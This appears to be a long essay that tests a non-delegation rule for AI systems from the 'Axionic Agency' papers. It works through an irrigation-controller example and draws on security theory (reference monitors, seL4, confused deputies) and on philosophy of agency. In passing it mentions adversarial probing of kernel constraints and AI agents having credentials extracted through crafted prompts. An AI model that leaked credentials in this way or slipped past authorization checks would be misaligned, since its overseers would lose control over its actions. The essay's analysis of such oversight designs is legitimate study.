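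*Axionic Agency VI.5 — Kernel Non-Simulability and the Stasis Regime* tested agents that could change their own kernels. It imposed non-delegation together with the two earlier constraints, kernel integrity and causal verification, while an adversary searched for weak points. The experiment was meant to show whether a system without a genuine evaluative kernel would eventually break one of the constraints. None did, but in most runs the rules eventually blocked every change that was more than cosmetic. The agent with a genuine kernel froze on every random seed before any imitator failed, so the hypothesis in the title remains undecided. A controller frozen in this way would never run an unauthorized command, but it would also reject useful software updates. The paper suggests limited, revocable delegation as one possible solution, which would mean relaxing the rule under test. The experiment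 used a toy system with a finite list of possible changes, so the list may have contributed to the freezing as much as the rules did.

### The reference monitor

The idea of sending every action through one checkpoint is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different clearances, some of whom might be hostile. Its central concept was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device against a list of what that program may do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it on every attempt, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

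The three premises behind P2′ closely follow these requirements. Actuators that accept only authorized actions correspond to a monitor that the system always invokes. A signing key that nobody else holds helps make the mechanism tamper-proof. The premise that the component authorizes only what it has rebuilt depends on its program being correct, and Anderson required a small mechanism so that people could check this. P2′ mainly adds recomposition. A reference monitor may let a program's own request through once it passes the check, while the Axionic kernel discards the request and issues its own.

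Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned the second requirement into a design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, so on the farm it would also cover the hand lever that a technician uses when the controller is off. They also warned against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as the valve does when it executes at two o'clock a command that the controller signed at ten.

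The Axionic tests are weakest on complete mediation. The prototype's pseudo agent tried to bypass the kernel and failed, but in a simulated world the programmer decides which paths exist. A real pump house has ways around the kernel, such as a maintenance port, a spare relay or an electrician with a key.

### The integrity proof for seL4

Researchers have gone beyond testing to formal proof for seL4, a widely used microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of C code. Programs on it act through capabilities, which are tokens that the kernel stores and that let their holder perform a particular operation on a particular object. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Thomas Sewell, Simon Winwood, Peter Gammie and colleagues proved that the kernel respects an access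 policy, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Informally, the theorem concerns a policy *p*, a running program *s*, and the state of the machine before and after one step of the kernel. If the earlier state fits *p*, then two things follow:

1. Every change between the two states is one that *p* allows *s* to cause.
2. The later state also fits *p*, so *s* has gained no authority beyond the policy.

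The theorem proved by Sewell and colleagues has two parts, integrity and authority confinement. Because the state after a step still fits the policy, the theorem applies again to the next step, and so to any number of steps. The result therefore covers every sequence of requests that programs can make. An earlier proof had shown that the C code behaves as its specification requires, so Sewell and colleagues could extend their result from the specification to the code.

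The theorem holds only if the policy describes the machine's initial configuration correctly and the hardware behaves as the model assumes. Programs that can pass capabilities to one another must count as a single party, because the kernel can't keep their authority separate. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards do, must be switched off or trusted, because their writes bypass the kernel's controls. The 2011 proof also assumed that the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the kernel were correct. Later work also checked the compiled program for some processors. Integrity limits only what a program can change, so the theorem doesn't rule out one program reading another's secrets.

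A comparable proof of P2′ would start from a model in which outside processes can do anything except forge signatures or touch the kernel's memory. The proof could show that whenever the valve executes action *a* on occasion *n*, the kernel has already authorized *a* for *n* from its own copy of the data, and nobody has used that authorization before. Order in time isn't enough to make an action "causally attributable", so the proof must also show that the valve's electronics switch on the current only in response to that authorization.

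The word "indirectly" in P2′ is harder to formalize. Integrity is a better model for it than noninterference, because P2′ lets the planner's advice influence what the controller does. Noninterference is a stronger kind of security theorem, which shows that one process has no influence on another at all. seL4 allows a program to send a message where the policy permits it, and the integrity theorem treats the message's arrival as an allowed change.

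Someone would then have to prove that the code carries out each step of recomposition correctly. For the canonical format, this would mean proving that if encode(*a*) = encode(*b*), then *a* = *b*. The proof would still rely on the assumptions that the key is secret, that signatures are hard to forge and that no second wire runs to the motor.

Part of this work is already done. A farm could run the planner and the controller as separate programs on seL4 and give only the controller a capability for the valve's interface. Under the theorem's conditions, the planner then could not alter the controller's memory or reach the interface directly. The controller's program would still need a proof. That looks feasible for watering commands because an engineer can specify exactly what it means to read and rebuild them.

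## Approval that follows someone else's decision

Suppose an engineer finishes that proof, and the program it covers approves every well-formed message the planner sends. The program recomposes and signs every command itself, so P2′ holds. But nothing in the pump house affects how long the water will run tonight, and anyone who wants to know would have to ask the planner's operators.

*Axionic Agency VI.4* concedes that the authorizing component may apply trivial criteria or act as a "rubber stamp" for outside recommendations, and still counts it as the accountable author of what follows. This concession matters because the paper justifies having a rule on the grounds that a system might keep satisfying every constraint an observer can check while an outside process took effective control. A controller that approves everything fits that description, and P2′ is one of the constraints it satisfies.

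In the farm's causal model, setting A (the approval) to "no" stops the water. A defender could cite this as evidence that the controller could have refused, but it shows only that the valve depends on A. A controller with rules to apply can receive a message and still refuse it. If a controller approves everything, A = P, and no message leads it to refuse. Somebody else could cut its output, but that doesn't show that the controller can refuse, since a plain wire can be cut too.

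### Eight possible messages

Suppose the planner can send eight different messages about valve 3, proposing 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 minutes. One controller executes all eight as sent. Another has the 60-minute limit, so it refuses 70 and 80 and executes the other six. The valve does something other than what the planner proposed for 0 of the 8 messages with the first controller and 2 of the 8 with the second.

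These figures describe possible messages, so an inspector may not be able to work them out from a log of actual ones. If the planner proposes 40 minutes every night for a year, both logs will contain 365 approvals and no refusals. A planner that learns about the limit will also stop proposing 70 and 80, so an effective limit tends to leave little evidence in the log. The inspector has to read the program or send test messages to get the figures.

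Even then the count can mislead. Suppose a third controller has no limit on minutes but refuses any watering that the tank can't supply. When the tank is full, this controller executes all eight messages, as does the controller that approves everything. When the tank holds only enough water for 30 minutes, the third controller refuses five of the eight.

| Controller | Differences when the tank is full | Differences when the tank holds 30 minutes' water |
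|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Has a 60-minute limit | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Checks the tank | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The tank-checking controller on a full-tank night resembles a driver in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978), whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with the car's speed and direction and never adjusts either. Frankfurt argues that the driver is still guiding the car's movement, because the driver is ready to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. He was arguing against theories that identify an action by what caused it beforehand. He thought an action should be identified by how the person is related to the movement while it is happening. Counting corrections would not distinguish this driver from someone asleep at the wheel, because neither makes any.

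A high count doesn't establish control either. A controller whose loose connection loses two messages in eight gets the same score as the one with the limit. To tell them apart, an inspector needs to know what the refusals depend on.

Frankfurt's standard and P2′ can also pick out different parties. The farm manager is ready at the shut-off all night but never authorizes anything. By Frankfurt's standard, the manager has some claim to be guiding the water, while a controller that approves everything has none. Under P2′, the controller is the author and the manager has no role.

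Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, develops Frankfurt's view further in this direction by replacing actual endorsement with a disposition to endorse. One of his reasons is a regress. If behaviour is mine only when I actually endorse it, it seems I must also endorse the endorsement, and so on. P2′ avoids the regress because it requires only the signature. But it requires a signature every time, and a signature counts even if it comes from a controller that would never withhold one.

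### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

Security engineers have terms for the gap between approving an action and deciding on it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions are the things it may do to objects it can reach directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has authority to read the file. That authority depends on both Alice's permissions and her behaviour.

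This sense of "authority" is wider than actuation authority, which excludes anything that needs someone else's approval. P2′ restricts something much closer to permission. In all three cases, only the controller has permission to open valve 3. But on a night when the tank is full, the planner can get all eight waterings through the controller that approves everything or the one that checks the tank, and only six through the one with the limit. A security officer's list of everyone with permission to use the valve would omit the planner in every case. Miller and Shapiro make this criticism of an earlier proposal to give such lists to officers investigating an incident.

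They add that permission depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the valve's electronics set the rules, the planner has no permission to open the valve. But an engineer could treat the electronics and the controller that approves everything as a single machine. The planner's message is then that machine's "open" command, which the planner has permission to use. P2′ therefore holds when the system is the electronics alone, but doesn't apply when the system includes the controller.

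A program can also misuse its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example, which Hardy calls a nearly true story, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a file called BILL, where it recorded charges. A user who named BILL as the debugging file could make the compiler overwrite the billing records. The compiler stayed within its permissions but used one of them for the wrong purpose. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) retells the story in a simplified form.

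The pump house could have the same problem. Suppose a tenant rents the fields watered by valves 1 to 3 and runs the planner, while valve 4 waters the grower's orchard. The planner sends "open valve 4 for 40 minutes". The controller, which has permission to open all four valves, rebuilds the command, finds that 40 is below its limit, signs the command, and opens the valve, although the tenant has no right to water the orchard. This satisfies P2′. None of the nine attack classes in the Axionic tests is simply a well-formed request for something the sender isn't entitled to.

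Capability systems reduce this risk by making each request carry the permission it relies on. A tenant with no capability for valve 4 therefore cannot refer to that valve in a request. A P2′ controller could also use capabilities by treating them as evidence, as it could credentials.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from confused-deputy attacks and show that capabilities can't prevent all of these attacks unless programs obey certain restrictions. For example, a deputy can defeat the protection by putting its own capabilities in a table and letting the client choose one, a case Leslie and Crockford (2026) consider in the mailing-list discussion *Confused deputy*. Crockford's principle is "You can always compromise your own security." A controller that approves every request similarly lets the requester decide what the valves do.

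### Whether anyone can forbid delegation

Some engineers conclude that a ban on delegation can't work. Suppose the rules forbid the controller to pass on its permission to open valve 3. The planner can still send a request, and the controller can carry it out. The planner then gets the watering it requested without any transfer of permission, so nobody has broken the rule. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, a review of access-control standards, argue that a ban only hides delegation, because a party with delegated permission can always relay requests or share its key. They therefore don't mark a standard down for having no way to express "do not delegate further".

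"Always" holds only if the two parties can communicate. Miller and colleagues stressed this condition when they answered critics who claimed that capability systems can't stop permissions from spreading. In the systems they defend, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has access to Bob, so a designer who distrusts Bob can withhold that access. A designer can also let data through while blocking capabilities. This defeats an attack published in 1984, in which a program with low clearance leaves a capability in shared memory for a program with high clearance to pick up.

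Blocking capabilities is not enough on the farm, because the planner doesn't need a capability to get a valve opened. It can send requests over a channel that carries only a valve number and a duration, and a controller that accepts them will open the valve. The grower could cut the channel, but then she would lose the use of the planner. P2′ keeps the channel open by design.

The argument therefore still applies to P2′. P2′ prevents the planner from acting with the controller's authority, but the planner can still make all the decisions, which is also delegation. The delegation now occurs in the controller's approval rule instead of the signed command.

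There are still good reasons to build the pump house with a controller that approves everything, even though this doesn't make last night's watering the controller's decision. If the planner holds thirty signed commands that work directly at the valve and the grower stops trusting it, she has to make the valve's electronics reject every one of them. If the planner instead depends on the controller, she can change that one program, and the planner loses control of the valves from the next message on. The message format also limits the planner to opening a valve for a number of minutes.

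### The case for open, limited delegation

If people will delegate anyway, a designer may do better to let them delegate small amounts of authority openly. Karp (2021), a specialist in capability security, asked other experts whether a workable system needs delegation. They concluded that it does, unless every token holder relays every request from people without one. If the system allows neither, people share tokens and the audit trail disappears. The problem-space report from the Decentralized Identity Foundation gives an everyday example. Alice has let Bob read a file, and Bob wants Carol to read it too. Bob has to ask Alice, and if she is away, he is more likely to give Carol his login than to wait.

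Karp gives a less obvious example in his guest post for DIF. Somebody has permission to query and update a database but has reached the system's limit on how many times a permission can be passed on. They want to run a query with a program they only half trust. It would be safest to give the program permission only to query, but the limit forbids that, so they hand over their own credential. Because of a rule meant to contain the permission, the program can now also make updates in their name. Fixed limits also break when organizations change. A maximum depth of three may work for every customer until one of them adds a security check that counts as a fourth step.

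Zagidulin and Caballero describe users who paste an access token into an AI agent's prompt so that it can act as them. An administrator then can't tell the agent's actions from the user's in the log, or revoke the agent's access without revoking the user's.

Karp's alternative is a request, such as "please do not delegate", which people can override if they record why. Limits on what a recipient may do remain enforceable, and access can still be revoked by a method that Miller and colleagues trace to 1974. In this method, Alice gives Bob access to a program that forwards his messages to Carol, and she keeps a switch that stops the program. If Bob shares his access with Ted, turning off the switch cuts off both of them.

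A forwarding program that also checked and rebuilt each message would be very close to the Axionic controller. The larger difference appears when nobody can reach the gate. In the certificate-based systems that Zagidulin and Caballero review, someone who holds a permission can pass on part of it by signing a new certificate, without contacting a server. If the valves accepted such certificates, a contractor could water the beans while the controller was out of order. But revocation needs a connection in every system they examined, so the grower might be unable to withdraw the contractor's permission during a network failure. P2′ rules out that risk, but the field can go dry while the controller is out of order. That may be the wrong choice for beans, though it is easier to defend for large payments.

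Zagidulin and Caballero advocate delegation, but on one point their proposal is close to the Axionic design. Because a clever prompt can extract a credential from an AI agent, they argue that the signing keys should sit outside the agent, in a more deterministic component that uses them on the agent's behalf. Someone has to write that component's criteria for when to sign.

### When outsiders shape the criteria

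Suppose the company that runs the planner also sells the grower her water. It supplied the controller and wrote the rules so that the controller refuses any watering shorter than 30 minutes. The controller refuses the messages for 10 and 20 minutes and executes the other six. It scores 2 of 8, the same as the controller with the grower's 60-minute limit, but its refusals increase the company's water sales.

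Philosophers have argued for decades about people in a similar position. The best-known argument is Derk Pereboom's, which Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out in order to reject it. Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White, and does, for selfish reasons. Pereboom describes four ways in which this might have come about:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates. It strengthens his selfish reasoning enough to guarantee the decision.
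2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene later.
3. Rigorous training at home and in his community gave Plum the same habits of reasoning.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens.

In each case Plum meets the conditions that various philosophers have thought sufficient for acting freely in a deterministic world. His decision comes from his character, and he wants to have the motive he acts on, responds to reasons, and can understand and apply moral reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between successive cases could justify a different verdict. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody else in a deterministic world is.

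Pereboom accepts that Plum *acts* in all four cases and denies only that he is free and morally responsible. If the same reasoning applied to the pump house, the company's influence over the rules would be a reason to doubt that the "accountable author" is accountable, but it wouldn't show that somebody else was the author.

Buckareff thinks Plum doesn't act at all in the first case, contrary to what Pereboom assumes. He accepts the standard theory's condition that an action must be caused in the right way, and argues that Plum's decision isn't. In an example he takes from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads my intentions from my brain and decides to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. My arm moves as I meant it to, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist, even if he makes it his policy to match my intentions every time. Likewise, Plum intends to make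 up his mind, but that intention leads to his decision through the intentions of the people with the button, so he starts the process without guiding it to its end. In the fourth case no other agent interferes, so Plum guides his own decision, and the argument from the first case to the fourth fails.

Pereboom argues in defence that passing influences change how people reason all the time. Someone whose team has just lost may be less generous that evening but is still an agent. Buckareff answers that nobody is using the lost match to steer that person towards a particular decision. On the farm, suppose the controller allows longer waterings when its temperature sensor reads high. A heatwave raises the reading, and so does an employee of the water company who holds a hairdryer to the sensor. The controller may receive the same numbers and produce the same signature in both cases. The only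 difference between influence and manipulation is then the employee's intention, which is outside the controller and which P2′ doesn't take into account.

A controller that approves everything looks much more like a prosthesis than like the neurophysiologist in Peacocke's example. The neurophysiologist has intentions of his own and can abandon his policy at any time. Buckareff contrasts him with a prosthesis that replaces damaged brain tissue and enables a patient to make decisions. The prosthesis has no intentions, and the decisions remain the patient's. Peacocke's example would help McFadzean if the controller were like the neurophysiologist and the planner were like the person with the intention, because the outcome would then be up to the controller, however faithfully it followed the planner.

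He also imagines an implanted device that carries out a person's intentions only when they match what its designer wanted. He argues that such a device carries out the designer's intentions by proxy. The controller with the grower's 60-minute limit is rather like this device, with the grower as designer. The neurophysiologist, the prosthesis and the implant can all occupy the same point in the causal chain, so we can't use that position to determine whose action results.

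Buckareff's theory of agency assumes a view of causation that he doesn't defend, and his reply covers only the first case. He is unsure how best to answer the second and third, which match the pump house most closely. Rules written at the factory resemble Plum's programming, and a limit that the controller has adjusted over years of harvest data from the planner resembles Plum's upbringing. Neither requires anybody to tamper with the controller on the night. Tampering with its memory during a check would break the isolation that the Axionic design requires, but applying the company's rules correctly would not.

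An inspection of the pump house's causal structure can therefore show that no unsigned command reaches the valve, that nobody alters a message during the check, and which messages the controller would refuse in which conditions. It would not show that two of these refusals protect the grower while the other two are used to sell her water.

We can test for this by asking whether the rules would have been different if the company had wanted something different. Suppose it had earned more from short waterings. If it would then have written a maximum instead of a minimum, the rules follow the company's interests. The same test could expose slow tuning through harvest data, and it would not flag a heatwave. Tracing the rules back to whoever wrote them would not work, because every controller's rules came from somewhere, and the grower's own limit would fail along with the company's minimum.

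A causal model can express the test only if it includes a variable for what the company wants, but the Axionic approach was supposed to identify authority without considering anyone's aims. Pereboom would add that the test is irrelevant to responsibility. He holds that Plum would be no more responsible if the manipulating machine had come into existence by chance. The grower still has a practical reason to care about the test, since rules that depend on the company's interests may change when those interests do.

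## Where the agent ends and its surroundings begin

P2′ requires every actuation to trace to an authorization made inside the agent, so applying it requires deciding what counts as inside. On the farm, there are at least three possibilities. The agent could be the approving routine, the small program that checks and signs commands. It could be the whole controller, a box that also contains a timer and some memory. Or it could be the controller and the planner together, if the grower bought them as one product and thinks of them as "the irrigation system".

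Suppose valve 3 opens on four nights, each for a different reason. On Monday the approving routine rebuilds the planner's message and signs the result. On Tuesday a wiring fault lets the controller's timer drive the valve without the routine. On Wednesday the valve accepts a command that the planner signed in advance. On Thursday a thief connects a battery to the motor. The table shows whether each watering came from an authorization inside the boundary.

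| What opened the valve | Approving routine only | Whole controller | Controller and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine's approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planner's signed command | No | No | Yes |
| Thief's battery | No | No | No |

The wiring and the events are the same in every column. Widening the boundary can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse, because the larger boundary contains everything inside the smaller one. Someone who wants a system to pass can therefore keep widening the boundary until it does.

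An inspector could guard against this by reporting the smallest boundary that still passes, much as Wu and colleagues look for minimal groups. But there may be more than one such boundary. If the valve needs signatures from two separate controllers, every watering traces to an authorization inside each controller, so each passes by itself.

The Axionic argument about actuation depends on drawing the agent's boundary narrowly. The harder question is whether the system itself makes that boundary the right one, whatever the purposes of the person describing it.

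### Tracing an action's causes backwards

One approach is to trace an action's causes back in time and measure how much of the causation occurs inside the agent. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) applies this to simulated creatures called animats. Its method for identifying causes comes from a paper that Larissa Albantakis, one of the four researchers, published with others the same year.

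An animat's brain has at most eight nodes (two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes), each on or off. The animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid 35 squares wide and 16 high, catching falling blocks of some sizes and avoiding others. A sensor is on only when a block is directly above it, so an animat needs some memory even to tell which way a block is drifting.

Juel and colleagues evolved animats under three conditions, using 50 populations of 100 animats for each condition over 30,000 generations. In the baseline condition, the animats had two sensors and had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. In another, they had the same task but only one sensor. In the hard condition, they had two sensors and had to catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3. The animats reached a success rate of 80% in 49 of the 50 baseline runs, 48 of the hard runs and only 11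 of the one-sensor runs.

To find the direct cause of a motor's state, *y*, the analysis searches the states that the sensors and hidden nodes had one step earlier. It picks the combination, *x*, that *y* does most to make probable. For a single motor, the strength of the connection is roughly

α = log₂ [ p(x | y) / p(x) ]

In one example, motor 1 was off at step 15, and the cause was the combined state of a sensor and a hidden node at step 14. The strength was 1.415 bits, meaning the motor's state made that combination about 2.7 times as probable. Juel and colleagues divide the strength equally among the nodes in the cause, so half of it counts as internal. The state of motor 2 and the joint state of the two motors each had a cause made up of one sensor and two hidden nodes, with a strength of 0.415 bits. In total, the hidden nodes account for about 1.26 of 2.245 bits, or 56%.

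The researchers then treated all the nodes in those causes as a new effect and looked for its causes one step earlier. They repeated this until only sensors remained or they had gone back 15 steps.

Among direct causes, the one-sensor animats had a larger hidden share than either of the other groups. In the hard condition, the causes involved more nodes than in the baseline condition, but the hidden share was similar. Further back, the causal chains in both of the more demanding conditions were stronger, longer and more complex than in the baseline condition, but again only the one-sensor animats had a larger hidden share. The comparison for the one-sensor condition uses the 11 successful runs. An animat that senses less apparently compensates by relying more on its own memory.

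Memory is not the same as control, though. Suppose the controller stores the planner's schedule on Sunday and carries it out all week. If we trace Thursday's watering back 15 minutes, every cause lies in the controller's memory, but tracing it back to Sunday leads to the planner. Juel and colleagues stopped at 15 steps to make their results comparable, and they leave open whether the causes of an event's causes are always causes of the event.

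They also decided in advance which nodes belonged to the animat. On the farm, enlarging the boundary to include the planner turns the planner's message from an input into an internal state, which raises the internal share even though the machinery hasn't changed. They acknowledge that researchers can't always draw an agent's borders beforehand, and suggest that researchers might use the same causal principles to find those borders by picking out groups of highly integrated nodes.

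### Looking for the part that adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from a list of variables and looks for the ones that behave like decisions. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would change its behavior if it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't be a different size if the pipe were wider.

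Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it goes left, its chance is 0.30, so it should go right. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if *q* stays at 0.9 but *p* falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slide to the side it didn't choose.

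An ordinary causal model of this example has three variables in a row: the mouse's choice (D), its position (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule for D, the slipperiness *p* for X and the cheese probability *q* for U.

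An experimenter can intervene in two ways. The first is to change the mouse's position, X, in one trial by putting the mouse on the left square, which gives it no chance to adapt its rule. The second is to change the mechanism that determines X, for example by making the floor more slippery in every trial, so that the mouse can learn from experience and adapt.

To find the arrows between nodes, the experimenter changes one node while holding all but one of the others fixed, and sees whether the remaining node responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese. The experimenter then tests which of these matters to the mouse for its own sake. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse's response to the cheese probability doesn't depend on anything the cheese affects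 in turn, although it disappears if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow for this kind of response "terminal". The variable whose mechanism it points to is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it comes from is a utility, something the agent is trying to get.

The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can freely change mechanisms in ways the agents can respond to. These conditions would be hard to meet outside a simulation. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, commented under zac_kenton's forum post that the work's main value is conceptual clarification and that practical algorithms are almost beside the point.

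If the farm replaces the pipe to valve 3 with one that delivers twice as much water per minute, a planner that keeps learning from the soil sensors will start requesting 20 minutes instead of 40. The controller will still approve anything up to 60. By this test, the planner's message is a decision and the controller's approval is part of the environment, like the ice, whereas P2′ makes the controller the author. In a similar case, where a human may override an agent's actions, Kenton and colleagues' diagram shows the possibly overridden action as a chance variable between the agent's decision and the outcome.

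Kenton and colleagues' procedure groups decisions by what they aim at, regardless of physical boundaries. It merges a human and a robot into one agent when both pursue exactly the same utility, which the researchers regard as a mistake to be fixed. It would also merge a planner and an adaptive controller that both worked for the largest harvest, however securely the engineers had separated them.

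The result also depends on how detailed the model is. In a common learning design, an "actor" picks actions using the estimates of a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. With all the variables included, the procedure finds two agents, because the actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly and the critic is trained to make its estimates accurate. With fewer variables, it finds one. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, while a commenter on the blog post *Discovering Agents* argues that the single-agent model is better.

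The same commenter objects that there is no clear line between a variable and a mechanism, since people can change their policy in response to a single event. The controller's 60-minute limit raises this problem. It belongs to the mechanism that connects messages to approvals if it is fixed in the program, but it looks like an ordinary variable if the grower sets it on a keypad every evening.

### Causation between levels

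Tracing an action's causes backwards gives no obvious place to stop. A person's arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and the motor neurons fire because of activity in the motor cortex. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, argue that causes at a single level can never explain how an action begins. They place the beginning in a higher level of the same system. They also criticize approaches like Kenton and colleagues' for modelling agents from the outside without explaining the mechanism that starts an action.

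The lower level consists of physical quantities, *x*, such as the states of neurons. The higher level consists of functions, *X*, of these quantities. *X* "supervenes" on *x*, which means that *X* cannot change unless *x* does. This creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks the higher level has effects, because any law that mentions *X* can be rewritten using *x* alone. The higher level then adds nothing to the explanation, and philosophers call such a level epiphenomenal.

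Ohmura and colleagues try to avoid this by adding a sequence of symbols, *c*, that specifies which equations the functions should satisfy. Suppose one function doubles a number, another adds 3, and *c* specifies that their order should not matter. Starting from 5, adding first gives 16 and doubling first gives 13, so the error is 3. The lower level then adjusts its quantities to reduce the error, for example by changing the number added from 3 to 0. On their account, an action begins when *c* switches to a different equation, which creates a new error and starts the lower level moving again.

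Leaving out the variables for the surroundings, their definition of causation from the higher level to the lower one is a pair of laws:

x(t + 1) = p(x(t), error(t))

c(T + 1) = P(c(T), w(T))

Here *w* stands for variables outside the lower-level quantities that determine *X*. The error depends on both *x* and *c*, so changing *c* can alter what happens to *x*. The law *P*, which changes the equations, plays the role of "I", and a system that contains such a law counts as an agent.

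The definition assumes that *c* follows its own law independently of the lower level, which is hard to accept for a real machine. A controller has to store *c* somewhere, presumably as electrical charges in memory. If we include those charges in *x*, then *x* also determines *c*, and the argument that *X* is epiphenomenal seems to apply to *c* too. Ohmura and colleagues keep *c* outside the supervenience relation and say the system can still be physically implemented, but they don't build one or report any experiments. Whether the higher level is independent may therefore depend on which physical quantities they assign to the lower level.

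The model is also little help in deciding whether the agent is the routine, the controller, or the controller with its planner. It assumes a distinction between system and environment and treats how a system determines its own boundary as a separate problem. It does draw a boundary between levels, but it places the agent's body and its environment together on the lower level, which several agents can share.

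### Whether the boundary is a matter of choice

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that there is no single correct boundary between an agent and its surroundings. They adopt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran and others, including that the system has a boundary and is the source of its own actions. They argue that each condition can be judged only relative to a prior commitment, and that the choice of commitment is arbitrary. They call the set of commitments a reference frame, and conclude that whether something is an agent depends on the frame.

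In Niels Bohr's example, a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Nan Jiang's work considers the same boundary for learning programs. One can draw it around a program's whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers of the network. Some important quantities change with the boundary, including which policy is optimal.

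For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model includes. In their thermometer example, if the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different thermometer would have been made if people measured temperature on a different scale. Similarly, if the model of the pump house includes a variable for the limit that the grower chose, choosing the limit is her decision. If it doesn't, her choice becomes part of how the controller responds to messages, and the approval can look like a decision that adapts to the size of the pipe.

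These answers are consistent with one another. Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermometer's mechanism is how people build thermometers from a blueprint in one model, and the whole process that produces them in the other. So although the answer depends on the choice of variables, there can still be a correct answer once someone specifies them.

Abel and colleagues make a stronger claim, that in some cases one plausible set of variables shows that an agent is present and another shows that there is none. The thermometer example doesn't support this, since every version includes a decision. Leaving out enough variables can easily hide an agent. If someone records only which way the mouse goes, not where it ends up or whether it eats, no experiment on that one variable can show that the mouse adapts. But this looks like missing evidence rather than an equally good model without an agent.

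The word "arbitrary" is also stronger than the examples support, because several boundaries can be plausible without being equally suitable for a given purpose. Kenton and colleagues give some advice on choosing variables, such as that it should be clear how to measure and change each one. Physics, where the term "reference frame" comes from, also has rules for converting between frames. A passenger can be still relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and anyone who knows the train's speed can work out one figure from the other. Abel and colleagues say they have not yet defined their frames mathematically or proved their main claim, so they have no comparable rule.

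### A boundary that hardware enforces

The agent's boundary seems easier to draw in an engineered system than for a person with a stick. The designer of the pump house can decide that the approving routine is the authorizing component, give it the only signing key, and isolate its memory, so that the planner can affect it only by sending a valve number and a duration.

An engineer can test this by holding the message fixed and changing everything else about the planner. If the approval never changes, the message is the only path from the planner to the approval. Two engineers who disagree about what an agent is should get the same result, so to this extent the boundary is a fact about the machine. The boundary gives P2′ a definite meaning because anyone can tell which side an authorization came from.

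But hardware often enforces several boundaries at once. The timer can't access the routine's memory, a locked case keeps visitors out of the controller, and a firewall may protect the controller and the planner together from the internet. The hardware doesn't determine which of these boundaries surrounds the agent, so the designer's choice still matters.

Each boundary also holds only against certain parties. Memory protection stops the planner from rewriting the approval rule, but someone with the update password can still do so through a channel the designer provided for this. The boundary may be intact on the night of the watering even though everything inside it came from elsewhere, like the water company's 30-minute minimum.

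Juel and colleagues suggest a stricter definition, on which an agent must define and maintain its own borders. The controller does neither, because a designer drew its borders and an electrician repairs them. Who built the borders makes no difference to whether the planner can open the valve by itself, but it does matter to what makes the controller an individual. A well-defined boundary is not enough to make something an individual, since a bank safe also has one, which its designer chose and its steel enforces.

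P2′ can therefore avoid most of the boundary problem if it applies to a named component. The engineer names the component that must approve actions, and tests show whether anything bypasses it. The problem returns when someone uses the rule to define an agent, because the engineer named the component before applying the rule.

### One controller with one fixed rule

Under P2′, the controller with the 60-minute limit is the author when it approves a 40-minute watering, even if the limit is part of its program and nobody can change it.

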